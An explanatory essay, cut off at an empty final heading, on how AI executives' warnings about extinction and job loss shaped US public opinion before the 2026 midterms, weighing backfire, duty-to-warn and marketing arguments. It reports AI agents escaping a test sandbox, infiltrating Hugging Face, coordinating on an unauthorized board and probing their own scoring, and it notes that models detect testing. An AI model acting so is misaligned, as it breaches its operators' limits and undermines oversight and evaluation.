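# How voters receive technology leaders' apocalyptic warnings about AI, and what those warnings do to political support

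## What technology leaders have told the public about AI

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have told the public that AI may cure most diseases and bring abundance, and also that it may wipe out a great many jobs or the human species. Both kinds of claim were in the news before the United States midterm congressional elections of 3 November 2026. People in politics and in the industry disagree about whether these claims turned voters against AI, gave them information they needed, or went mostly unnoticed while they worried about other things.

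Apocalyptic framing presents AI as a force that will transform or destroy human life. It includes both hype, meaning promises of vast benefits such as cures or wealth for all, and doom, meaning warnings of catastrophe such as extinction or mass unemployment. Many of these messages come from frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable models. The main ones are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

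Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or that people permanently lose control to it. Those who worry about it mostly have in mind superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human intelligence. Proximate harms are those people can see now or expect soon, such as a lost job, a higher power bill, or harm to a child. Mass unemployment is hard to classify. A forecast that millions of office jobs will vanish is a doom message because of its scale, but for someone who holds one of those jobs it is also a warning of proximate harm.

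In polling, favorability is how well people think of something, such as a politician, a company or AI itself. Pollsters often report it as the favorable share minus the unfavorable share. Salience is how important an issue is to voters compared with other issues. A person can dislike AI, and even believe that it might end the human race, and still pick a candidate based on the price of groceries. AI has low favorability and low salience for that person, so a warning that makes them like AI even less will not necessarily change their vote.

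### 2023 to early 2026

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction are older than ChatGPT. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Ball mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking's regular warnings. In 2023, leading figures in the industry began to give such warnings too. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, left Google that year to "talk about the dangers of AI" more freely.

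On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee about rules for AI. Senator Josh Hawley wondered at the start whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman said it could be "a printing press moment" if people worked together to make it one. Asked later for his greatest fear, he gave a warning that was mild compared with other predictions of doom, saying, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," and that he wanted to work with the government to prevent it (CBS News, *Father of ChatGPT*). He also suggested that the federal government might license and test models above some threshold of capability.

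Two weeks later Altman signed a much blunter warning. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The other signers included Hinton, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The sentence gives no probability or date, which probably helped it attract so many signers, since they needed only to think the risk deserved serious attention.

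The warnings about work became more specific. In early 2025 the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon asked Gates, "Will we still need humans?" Gates replied, "Not for most things", according to The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Unlike the extinction sentence, this forecast gives a number and a time frame, so listeners, such as students close to graduation or parents paying their fees, can tell whether it is about them.

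Amodei returned to the dangers in January 2026 with a 19,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Semafor's summary, AI "better than humans at essentially everything" might be two years away, and the dangers included an AI seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. He also saw some danger inside democracies, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he supported laws to protect civil liberties against powerful AI. But he cautioned that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team at Anthropic, announced on social media that he was leaving to write poetry. He wrote that the world "is in peril", though "not just from AI".

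In March 2026 two more chief executives drew attention for remarks about AI and ordinary people rather than extinction. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported that Altman said AI is unpopular but that people will someday treat it as a utility and pay for it. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts, went much further in an interview on the business channel CNBC. He said that AI would damage "the economic and therefore political power" of highly educated voters, whom he described as often female and mostly Democratic, while working-class people with vocational training, often men, would gain ground. In his view, only AI's value to the military could explain to Americans why they should accept "the risk of disrupting the very fabric of our society". Unlike most warnings from these years, which treat the public as one group that AI will either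 save or ruin, Karp's identified winners and losers and linked the losers to a political party.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the summer of 2026

By mid-2026 the companies' own statements had turned to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their successors with little human help. Anthropic raised it in a post on its website on 4 June, writing that the world would benefit from having "the option" of slowing or temporarily halting work on the most capable models, a passage that Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted. By September The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) was describing the post as a call "to slow or suspend development", which is a stronger request than asking for the option to do so.

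An event in July gave people something concrete to point to. OpenAI revealed that during a security test, its models had broken out of their closed environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models and code. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mostly to find out how the test was scoring them. Within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also escaped test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their tests, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

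Amodei conceded that the break-in hurt no one and did very little economic damage, but he still called it one of his two main reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. He worried that more capable agents with the same disposition could do enormous harm. A reader can accept the facts of the incident without accepting that extrapolation. Before July, though, a warning about losing control of AI had to rest mostly on argument, laboratory tests or the speaker's authority.

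On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement with 1,171 signatures, including Amodei's. It warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities run ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signers asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Meta's leaders were not among the signers in 2023, but the chief scientist of Meta AI signed this statement. According to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Around the same time, Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up.

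### September 2026

The warning that reached the most people came from Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt.

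Coxon's posts are more careful than the phrase that made the headlines. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him at greater length, including his explanation of why people with such fears carry on. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not taken the stakes to heart, while those at Anthropic have but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

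Much of Coxon's account was about other people's beliefs, which outsiders could not check. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private. But the next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there, confirmed the central point under his own name. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend.) "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

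Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it. Other people who know the technology well put the risk far lower or far higher. Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models is low and that he was worried instead about a superintelligence that might arise from recursive self-improvement. When the BBC programme *Newsnight* put the estimate to Hinton on 9 September, he called it "not unreasonable".

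According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* counted 142 million views on X. Views are a poor measure of how many voters took the warning in, because X counts each time a post appears on a screen, and many of those screens are outside the United States. Still, few statements about AI have spread as widely, and members of Congress from both parties responded within two days. Axios' reporters found it odd that a "low-level" employee with four months at Anthropic had set off the national conversation when Amodei and others had given similar warnings for years. They attributed this to tone and timing. Ball wondered whether the posts were a last straw after months of growing unease. Neither explanation is easy to test, but the Hugging Face break-in had happened less than two months earlier.

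On 12 September Amodei himself published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on his own website. Its central demand was "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could use a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is alarming, but it concerns damage to computers and money, whereas Hubinger's estimate was about everybody dying.

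Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting model training. Altman wrote the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right and that he had long been warning about AI himself.

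In the last weeks of the campaign, an American who followed the news could have heard the heads of two rival AI companies, and the richest man in the industry, agree that AI was moving too fast. On 30 November, after the vote, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

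### The promises beside the warnings

Hype messages were at least as common as warnings in these years, and just as sweeping. A February 2026 New York Times article, later carried by The Star, includes some of the industry's promises: AI is the new electricity, it is bigger than fire, and nobody needs to save for retirement because everyone will be rich. The article also cites earlier predictions that radio would bring perpetual peace and television would end war.

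Unusually, the same person often delivered both the promises and the warnings. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman told senators that OpenAI wanted to build tools that could one day help with climate change and "curing cancer", and that the benefits of its existing products "vastly outweigh the risks". His longer written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), repeated a comparison by Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, who had said that tools like ChatGPT might matter as much as the printing press, electricity, the wheel or fire. Later that month, Altman signed the extinction statement.

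Amodei often described AI's benefits and risks in the same text. His September essay opens with his belief that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", speed up economic growth and bring about "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". He then writes about his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and only after that turns to the risks. Anthropic's June post, *When AI builds itself*, sets "enormous good for the world" in science and healthcare beside the danger of losing control. The employees' July statement begins with the hope of "a dramatically better future". Even Coxon, who was urging his colleagues to reconsider their work, wrote that AI would soon "revolutionize any field overnight".

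Technology leaders' promises and warnings about AI share the premise that it is about to become enormously powerful. People who accept that premise can consistently believe both, expecting real benefits if the builders are careful and catastrophe if they are not. The two messages are harder for a listener to reconcile because they cover the same few years. Amodei expects most major diseases to have cures within five to ten years, while Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within ten years at more than one in ten. Axios described the industry as asking Americans to put up with great disruption for a future that its own builders call "miraculous or apocalyptic".

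Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has stuck to a hopeful message about AI. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage by spreading a "doomer narrative" about it.

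## The dispute over whether the warnings have harmed AI's standing or informed the public

Huang was still making this complaint at the end of April 2026, when he called predictions of large job losses "counter-productive, and in fact hurtful" and paraphrased Amodei's forecast about graduate jobs without naming him (The National, 2026). He wanted guardrails, the rules or technical limits that keep AI safe, but Fortune (2026) reported that he thought it "ridiculous" to scare people with talk of an existential threat or the destruction of democracy. Huang, who is a chief executive himself, attributed such talk to a "God complex" that people develop once they take that job.

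Several other people in technology and politics agree with Huang that the industry's leaders have frightened the public and turned it against a useful technology. Those giving the warnings answer that the danger is real and voters are entitled to hear about it from the people who know most. The two sides disagree about facts, such as how dangerous AI is and how the warnings affected public opinion, and about what a good outcome would be. If the warnings lead more voters to demand strict rules for AI, Huang's side will probably consider that damage, while many of those giving the warnings would consider it success.

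### The backfire argument

In March, David Sacks, the White House AI czar, said on the *All-In Podcast* that the industry's chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Axios connected his complaint with remarks that included Karp's prediction that educated women would lose political power and Amodei's statement that he could not rule out that Claude is conscious.

The reasoning is roughly that few people can judge for themselves what AI will do in five years, so they take their cue from the people who build it. If the builders keep saying that AI will take people's jobs or kill them, people will sensibly want less of it. They will object to data centers (the buildings full of computers that AI runs on), vote for politicians who promise to hold AI back, and avoid tools that would have helped them. Huang has also said that Americans' lower trust in AI is helping China to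 out-innovate them. He fears that when "90% of the messaging" is pessimistic, as TechSpot quoted him, the industry is "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful.

So far, his worry about investment looks like the weakest part of this argument. Axios pointed out that a bleak message can appeal to investors while putting off consumers, because it makes the technology sound immensely powerful and suggests that only a few companies can build it safely. Anthropic, whose chief executive is one of the most persistent warners, raised $30 billion in February 2026. One company's fundraising cannot show what investors would have done if there had been fewer warnings, but it gives little sign that the warnings scared them off.

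Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, but by the spring of 2026 he had moved towards the critics' side. Amodei again warned of a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that it gave access to only a few partners. Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and said that the doomerism had not helped, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for the same business customers. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quoted an April memo in which Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI, and that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time".

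Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, criticized both the content and the effect of the warnings. In a Fox News interview in September, a week after Coxon's posts, he said that predictions of AI ending humanity had "no rooting in a technical reality" and that Americans should not take them at face value. He blamed effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who worry about AI. Sankar called it "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult", and said it had been prophesying disaster since the early 2000s, before today's systems existed. He wanted the country to focus on using AI to create jobs and prosperity. Townhall (2026), a conservative site that sided with him, expressed concern that an imagined apocalypse was becoming the starting point for public policy. It argued that lawmakers should address concrete problems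 such as fraud, deepfakes and hacking, many of which existing laws already cover.

Sankar's argument depends on the warnings being false, whereas Huang or Altman could be right about the effect on the public even if the danger were real. The prophecy's age does not show that it is false. People predicted flying machines long before any flew, and those giving warnings in 2026 cited events from that summer, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Sankar's own chief executive, Karp, had also given one of the most alarming interviews of the year, which makes Sankar's position awkward.

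The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, reaches a similar conclusion about the cause, but as a critic of the industry. The first of his five reasons for the hostility is that people fear AI because the firms selling it told them to expect the worst. He thinks the companies did this for money, to impress Wall Street and scare businesses into adopting AI, and he sees "poetic justice" in the result. Against the objection that people always distrust new technology, he cites older Pew Research Center surveys that found Americans warm towards the early internet and, in 2015, towards technology companies.

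Krugman's other four reasons have little to do with apocalyptic framing. Employers and search engines force AI on people who did not ask for it. Data centers take up land, power and water. Technology companies had already lost the public's goodwill by 2022, when ChatGPT was released. People also associate AI with a handful of very rich men. Krugman does not say how much each reason contributes. On his account, AI might well have been unpopular even if every chief executive had kept quiet, whereas Sacks and Huang imply that the warnings did much more of the harm.

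A commentary carried by Dossier after the midterms made the strongest political claim for the backfire argument. "Americans didn’t vote against AI," the author concluded. "They voted against Dario’s creepy brand of it." The author, who is enthusiastic about AI, usefully distinguishes opposing a technology from distrusting people who say it could destroy humanity while they race to sell it. But the author concedes that AI was not the focal point of the election, and cites surveys about jobs and trust in business but no evidence of why people voted as they did.

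### The retreat from job forecasts

In May 2026 Altman and Amodei both made their warnings less frightening, at least about work. Altman told the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he was "delighted to be wrong", because he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had. A year earlier he had warned that entire categories of jobs could vanish, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*.

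Amodei changed his position less. He now said that when AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent can expand and multiply what the worker produces. Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* called this an admission that his forecast was wrong, which seems too strong. If each worker produces several times as much, employers will keep them all only if customers want several times as much. Amodei suggested that cheaper AI could create such demand, according to Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026), but if it doesn't, his original fear may still come true.

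People at his company also gave differing messages. In the same week as Altman's interview, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference on AI ethics that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) treated the two appearances as evidence of how far apart the companies were.

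Altman and Amodei softened their warnings about job losses while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) connected the new tone with those plans in its headline. Altman said he changed his forecast because the losses had not arrived, which is a good reason to change one. He may also have been influenced by the planned share sale, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

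The retreat also covered only jobs. Altman and Amodei grew more alarmed over the summer about losing control of AI, and by September both were calling for a slower pace. Americans who were reassured in May about the future of office work could hear warnings in September about humanity's survival.

### The attack on Altman's home and the argument about violence

Some critics think that apocalyptic talk makes AI unpopular and, worse, will lead a few listeners to violence. Their main example is an attack on Altman's home in San Francisco before dawn on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail that set an outside gate alight. Nobody was injured. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside, according to the U.S. Attorney's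 Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

Police found Moreno-Gama with kerosene, a lighter and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". According to the federal complaint, the document called for killing AI chief executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and contained an admission that he had tried to kill the executive he had targeted. He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder, and he also faces federal charges.

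Journalists had interviewed him three months earlier, so more is known about his reasons than usual in such cases. Longview Investigations, which makes the podcast *The Last Invention*, found him on a chat server called Stop AI, where he was asking whether talk of violence would get him banned. In a private message he wrote that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the head of a health insurance company.

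In the January interview, Moreno-Gama said he had come to fear AI through "the arguments of people like Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark, Connor Leahy". All three campaign against the race to build superhuman AI, and none runs a frontier AI company. Moreno-Gama thought their opponents mostly lacked good answers, and believed that if more people knew what he knew, they would band together to stop it. When the interviewer asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said one person would not make "that much of a dent".

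His lawyer, however, told reporters in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. His parents said that his mental health problems were recent and that he had never harmed anyone. The interviewer had found him earnest and cogent in January, but that is weak evidence of his mental state in April. Illness and beliefs may both have played a part. His beliefs would explain why he chose Altman, and illness might explain why he turned to violence when very few people with the same beliefs ever have.

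Altman himself first suspected the press. In a blog post that day, he mentioned an "incendiary" profile of him in *The New Yorker* and said that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reported. He asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

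Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that Altman had himself done much to inflame the debate. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Someone who believed that could hardly stay calm, and the columnist asked why the public should not, peacefully, "freak out". He also suggested that people who think they can rein in AI companies through votes and laws will be much less likely to turn to violence. If so, the lack of a political outlet would be more dangerous than the warnings.

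In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) makes the fullest argument that the rhetoric itself is dangerous. People who believe the end is near will accept more risk and more readily support extreme acts to prevent it, since ordinary moral rules seem not to apply in the last days. Abrams finds this pattern in the terrorist group Islamic State, in white supremacists who want to hasten the collapse of society, and in Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who spent nearly twenty years bombing people in the name of stopping modern technology. A case closer to AI is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to believe that AI threatened humanity.

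These cases show that apocalyptic belief and violence sometimes go together, but not how often, because Abrams picked them for being violent. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. If believing in a coming apocalypse were enough to make people dangerous, the country would be far more violent. Some violence over AI also has nothing apocalyptic about it. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the house of an Indianapolis city councilor who supported a data center project, and left a note that read "no data centers".

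Even so, a small effect on a few unstable people could matter a great deal to the executives whose addresses were on the list. Abrams thinks it is "absolutely necessary" for AI leaders to be open about risks, but wants them to use facts rather than fear. Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, strongly condemned the attack, as did Yudkowsky.

### The duty to warn

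Coxon thinks the public has heard too little, because insiders tone down in public what they fear in private. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," he wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. He told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly" because serious leaders in the industry are already on record as thinking extinction is possible.

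One argument for a duty to warn is that AI companies know about advances before the public does. They work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later models months in advance, so they are often warning about progress that voters and the government cannot observe. Coxon gave the example of models that recognize when someone is testing them, which he described as "just a daily fact" of working with these systems. If insiders stay silent, everyone else learns of such developments late, perhaps from an accident, when there is less time to write rules. Supporters of a duty to warn also argue that the public should have a say in whether to take the risk, since the danger falls on people who never agreed to it.

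Hubinger acted on this when he backed Coxon in public while still working for Anthropic. Amodei agrees that people must hear about the danger, and wrote in his January essay that "Humanity needs to wake up". But he also asked for a "sober, fact-based" discussion of the risks, which is close to what Abrams asks for. The two sides therefore agree more on tone than the slogans suggest. They disagree more sharply over whether an honest estimate can ever sound calm, since Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is frightening however soberly he puts it.

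The argument for a duty to warn fails if the risk is imaginary. A false alarm would make people anxious for nothing, and might deprive them of treatments or jobs that AI would have brought. But the warners do not need to be certain, because someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a hundred still has a strong reason to tell the people at risk. Critics who reject the duty must therefore think either that the danger has no technical basis, as Sankar does, or that telling people does more harm than good.

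Forlini (2026), a reporter who covers AI every day, objected on more practical grounds that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next" because he does not say what people should do. This is a little unfair, since Coxon did name remedies, though only ones that chief executives and governments could carry out. An ordinary reader of his posts can do little more than vote, write to a representative or join a campaign.

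Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, wrote that he hoped "warnings like these" would help his colleagues see the need for broad action on regulation. Axios, by contrast, wrote in March that the doomsday talk "could backfire" if it encouraged voters to push for rules.

### Why they build what they warn about

Amodei is building a technology that he thinks could be catastrophic. His reason, in Axios' paraphrase, is that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong guardrails before less careful competitors do. This assumes that somebody will build it whatever Anthropic does, and that Anthropic would be more careful than the others. If both are true, Anthropic would make the world less safe by dropping out.

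The standard objection is that every company can believe this about itself. If they all do, they all race, and the race wears away the care that was supposed to justify it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is named after a game theory puzzle in which each player does best by carrying on, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. Coxon went further in posts that the Croatian site Dalmacija Danas translated in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. He argued that a gamble this large should not start in a private company's workplace chat, and that anyone who wants to rush towards a solution for alignment should first be extraordinarily sure that no better path exists.

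Amodei's answer of sorts is to ask everyone to slow down together, as he did in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar point, writing that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once people take in how serious the stakes are, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Someone in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to stop and still keep going, so continuing to build does not prove that the warnings are insincere. Voters who don't think in those terms may still see it as hypocrisy, especially since the course Amodei calls responsible has also made Anthropic extremely valuable.

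Axios illustrated the resulting problem for the companies with two imagined people. One is a mid-career manager who uses AI as a search engine and to tidy up emails, and finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive. The other works at Anthropic and watches unreleased models improve every day. If a company tells the manager that today's AI will transform her life, the claim seems inflated given her own experience. If it tells her that tomorrow's AI could be vastly more powerful, perhaps dangerously so, she wants to know why the company is racing to build it. If the companies said little, they would be accused of concealment after the next break-in.

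### What each side should expect to find

If the backfire argument is right, people who read a doom message in an experiment should like AI less than people who read something neutral, and the change should last. In the polls, opinion of AI should have fallen most after widely reported warnings, especially among people who noticed them, and it should have recovered a little when Altman and Amodei softened their job forecasts in May. The reasons people give for disliking AI should also resemble what the leaders have told them. If people complain mainly about power bills, forced use at work or billionaires, Krugman's other reasons explain more of the dislike.

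The duty-to-warn argument implies a different response to fear. People who hear the warnings should understand the danger better and want specific measures, such as testing, limits on the speed of development or an international agreement, but they need not stop using a chatbot they find helpful. They should also believe the people warning them, at least somewhat, and some should act on the warnings. If listeners feel only dread, or assume the warnings are a sales pitch, the warnings have not done what Coxon and Hubinger hoped.

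Both sides expect the warnings to make people more worried, so a poll that finds only rising worry cannot settle the dispute. Experiments that measure several outcomes can show whether the same message lowers people's opinion of AI, raises their support for rules, or does both. If it does both, the two sides will still disagree about whether the warnings were worth it, which depends on how large the danger is.

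## The views that the warnings are marketing, or beside the point for voters

Both sides of that dispute assume that the warnings are sincere and that voters are listening. Some critics doubt the first assumption and think that talk of doom advertises the companies and draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Others think the warnings' sincerity hardly matters to an election, because most people judge AI by how it affects their jobs, bills and children, and by who is making money from it.

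### Doom as advertising

Warning that a product could kill everybody also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, as Serazio (2026) pointed out in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, a month after Coxon's posts. The sales pitch is aimed less at voters than at the investors and businesses that Krugman had in mind, including executives who are deciding whether to buy AI software for thousands of employees and do not want a competitor to adopt it first.

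In March, Axios quoted two people from the communications business on the warnings. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive who co-hosts the podcast *Communication Breakdown*, said the bleak talk was partly fundraising, partly companies justifying their existence, partly playing to an audience and "probably a little part ego, too". Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said that some executives are truly worried. He added that their honesty could make up for America's slowness to regulate without slowing the companies' growth, which suggests that even sincere warnings could serve the executives' interests.

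A more concrete example comes from system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a new model's training, failures and safety tests. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model's behavior but left out the human prompts and interventions involved, which made GPT-4 look more independent than it was. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others retold such stories, and Quanta Magazine (2026) suggested that companies volunteer them because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". But the GPT-4 story is only one case and concerns an old model, and METR has since investigated the much stranger behavior of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

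Another version of the theory is that the companies want the government to treat AI as too dangerous for anyone else to build. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Altman's suggestion to the Senate in 2023 that the government license the most capable models fits this pattern, since a license costs a giant company little and might keep out a start-up. But Altman did not mention extinction to the senators. He listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, according to *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Extinction would have been the most frightening risk to raise if he wanted to scare lawmakers into shutting out his competitors.

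### Distraction from present harms

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid answering for harms that people already know about. She also finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown in September, just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms.

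Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, make a similar complaint on their podcast. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) reviewed clips of a panel on AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted in late April. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders brought up data centers and labor only in asides. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because nobody in debates about nuclear war imagines that the bombs make decisions, whereas in debates about rogue AI the danger seems to come from the machine, and the people who build it, install it and profit from it are left out.

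This is the strongest part of the distraction argument, because whom or what voters blame affects what they ask for. Someone who fears a future superintelligence will probably want an international treaty or a pause, while someone who blames an employer for replacing staff with software can join a union or vote for a candidate who promises to protect jobs. After the midterms, the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 lamented in the blurb for a November episode that top Democrats were moving closer to "AI safety" grifters even though voters had rejected AI boosters and data centers.

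Bender and Hanna have less evidence that attention to existential risk crowds out other subjects. They complain that Senator Chuck Schumer devoted one of his nine AI Insight Forums to existential risk, but the other eight covered other subjects. The researchers Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in experiments and found little support for it.

Bender also doubts the technology itself. She told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025), she compared *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, to fan fiction posing as policy advice. In May 2026 she described AI agents as text generators that people have connected to other software, which results in random actions. The agents that worked together against Hugging Face in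 July are hard to describe that way. The incident fits Maréchal's point about responsibility much better, since people at OpenAI ran the test and failed to contain the agents.

Ball thinks the companies have cultivated a myth of very clever men whose inventions the rest of us cannot understand, and that they may now believe it themselves. Journalists then assume that the people making AI know best. When Hinton told *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10 percent was not unreasonable, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball complains that nobody asked where the number came from. This is fair, but an interviewer could challenge the estimate without assuming that it was invented for profit.

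Not all critics think the warnings are cynical. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, asks why companies that expect extinction do not shut their systems down, and looks for the answer mainly in ideology. She traces the warnings to a set of beliefs that includes longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a leading moral priority. People who believe this could sincerely regard today's harms as small, and so neglect them without intending to distract anyone.

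### What those who warn stand to gain

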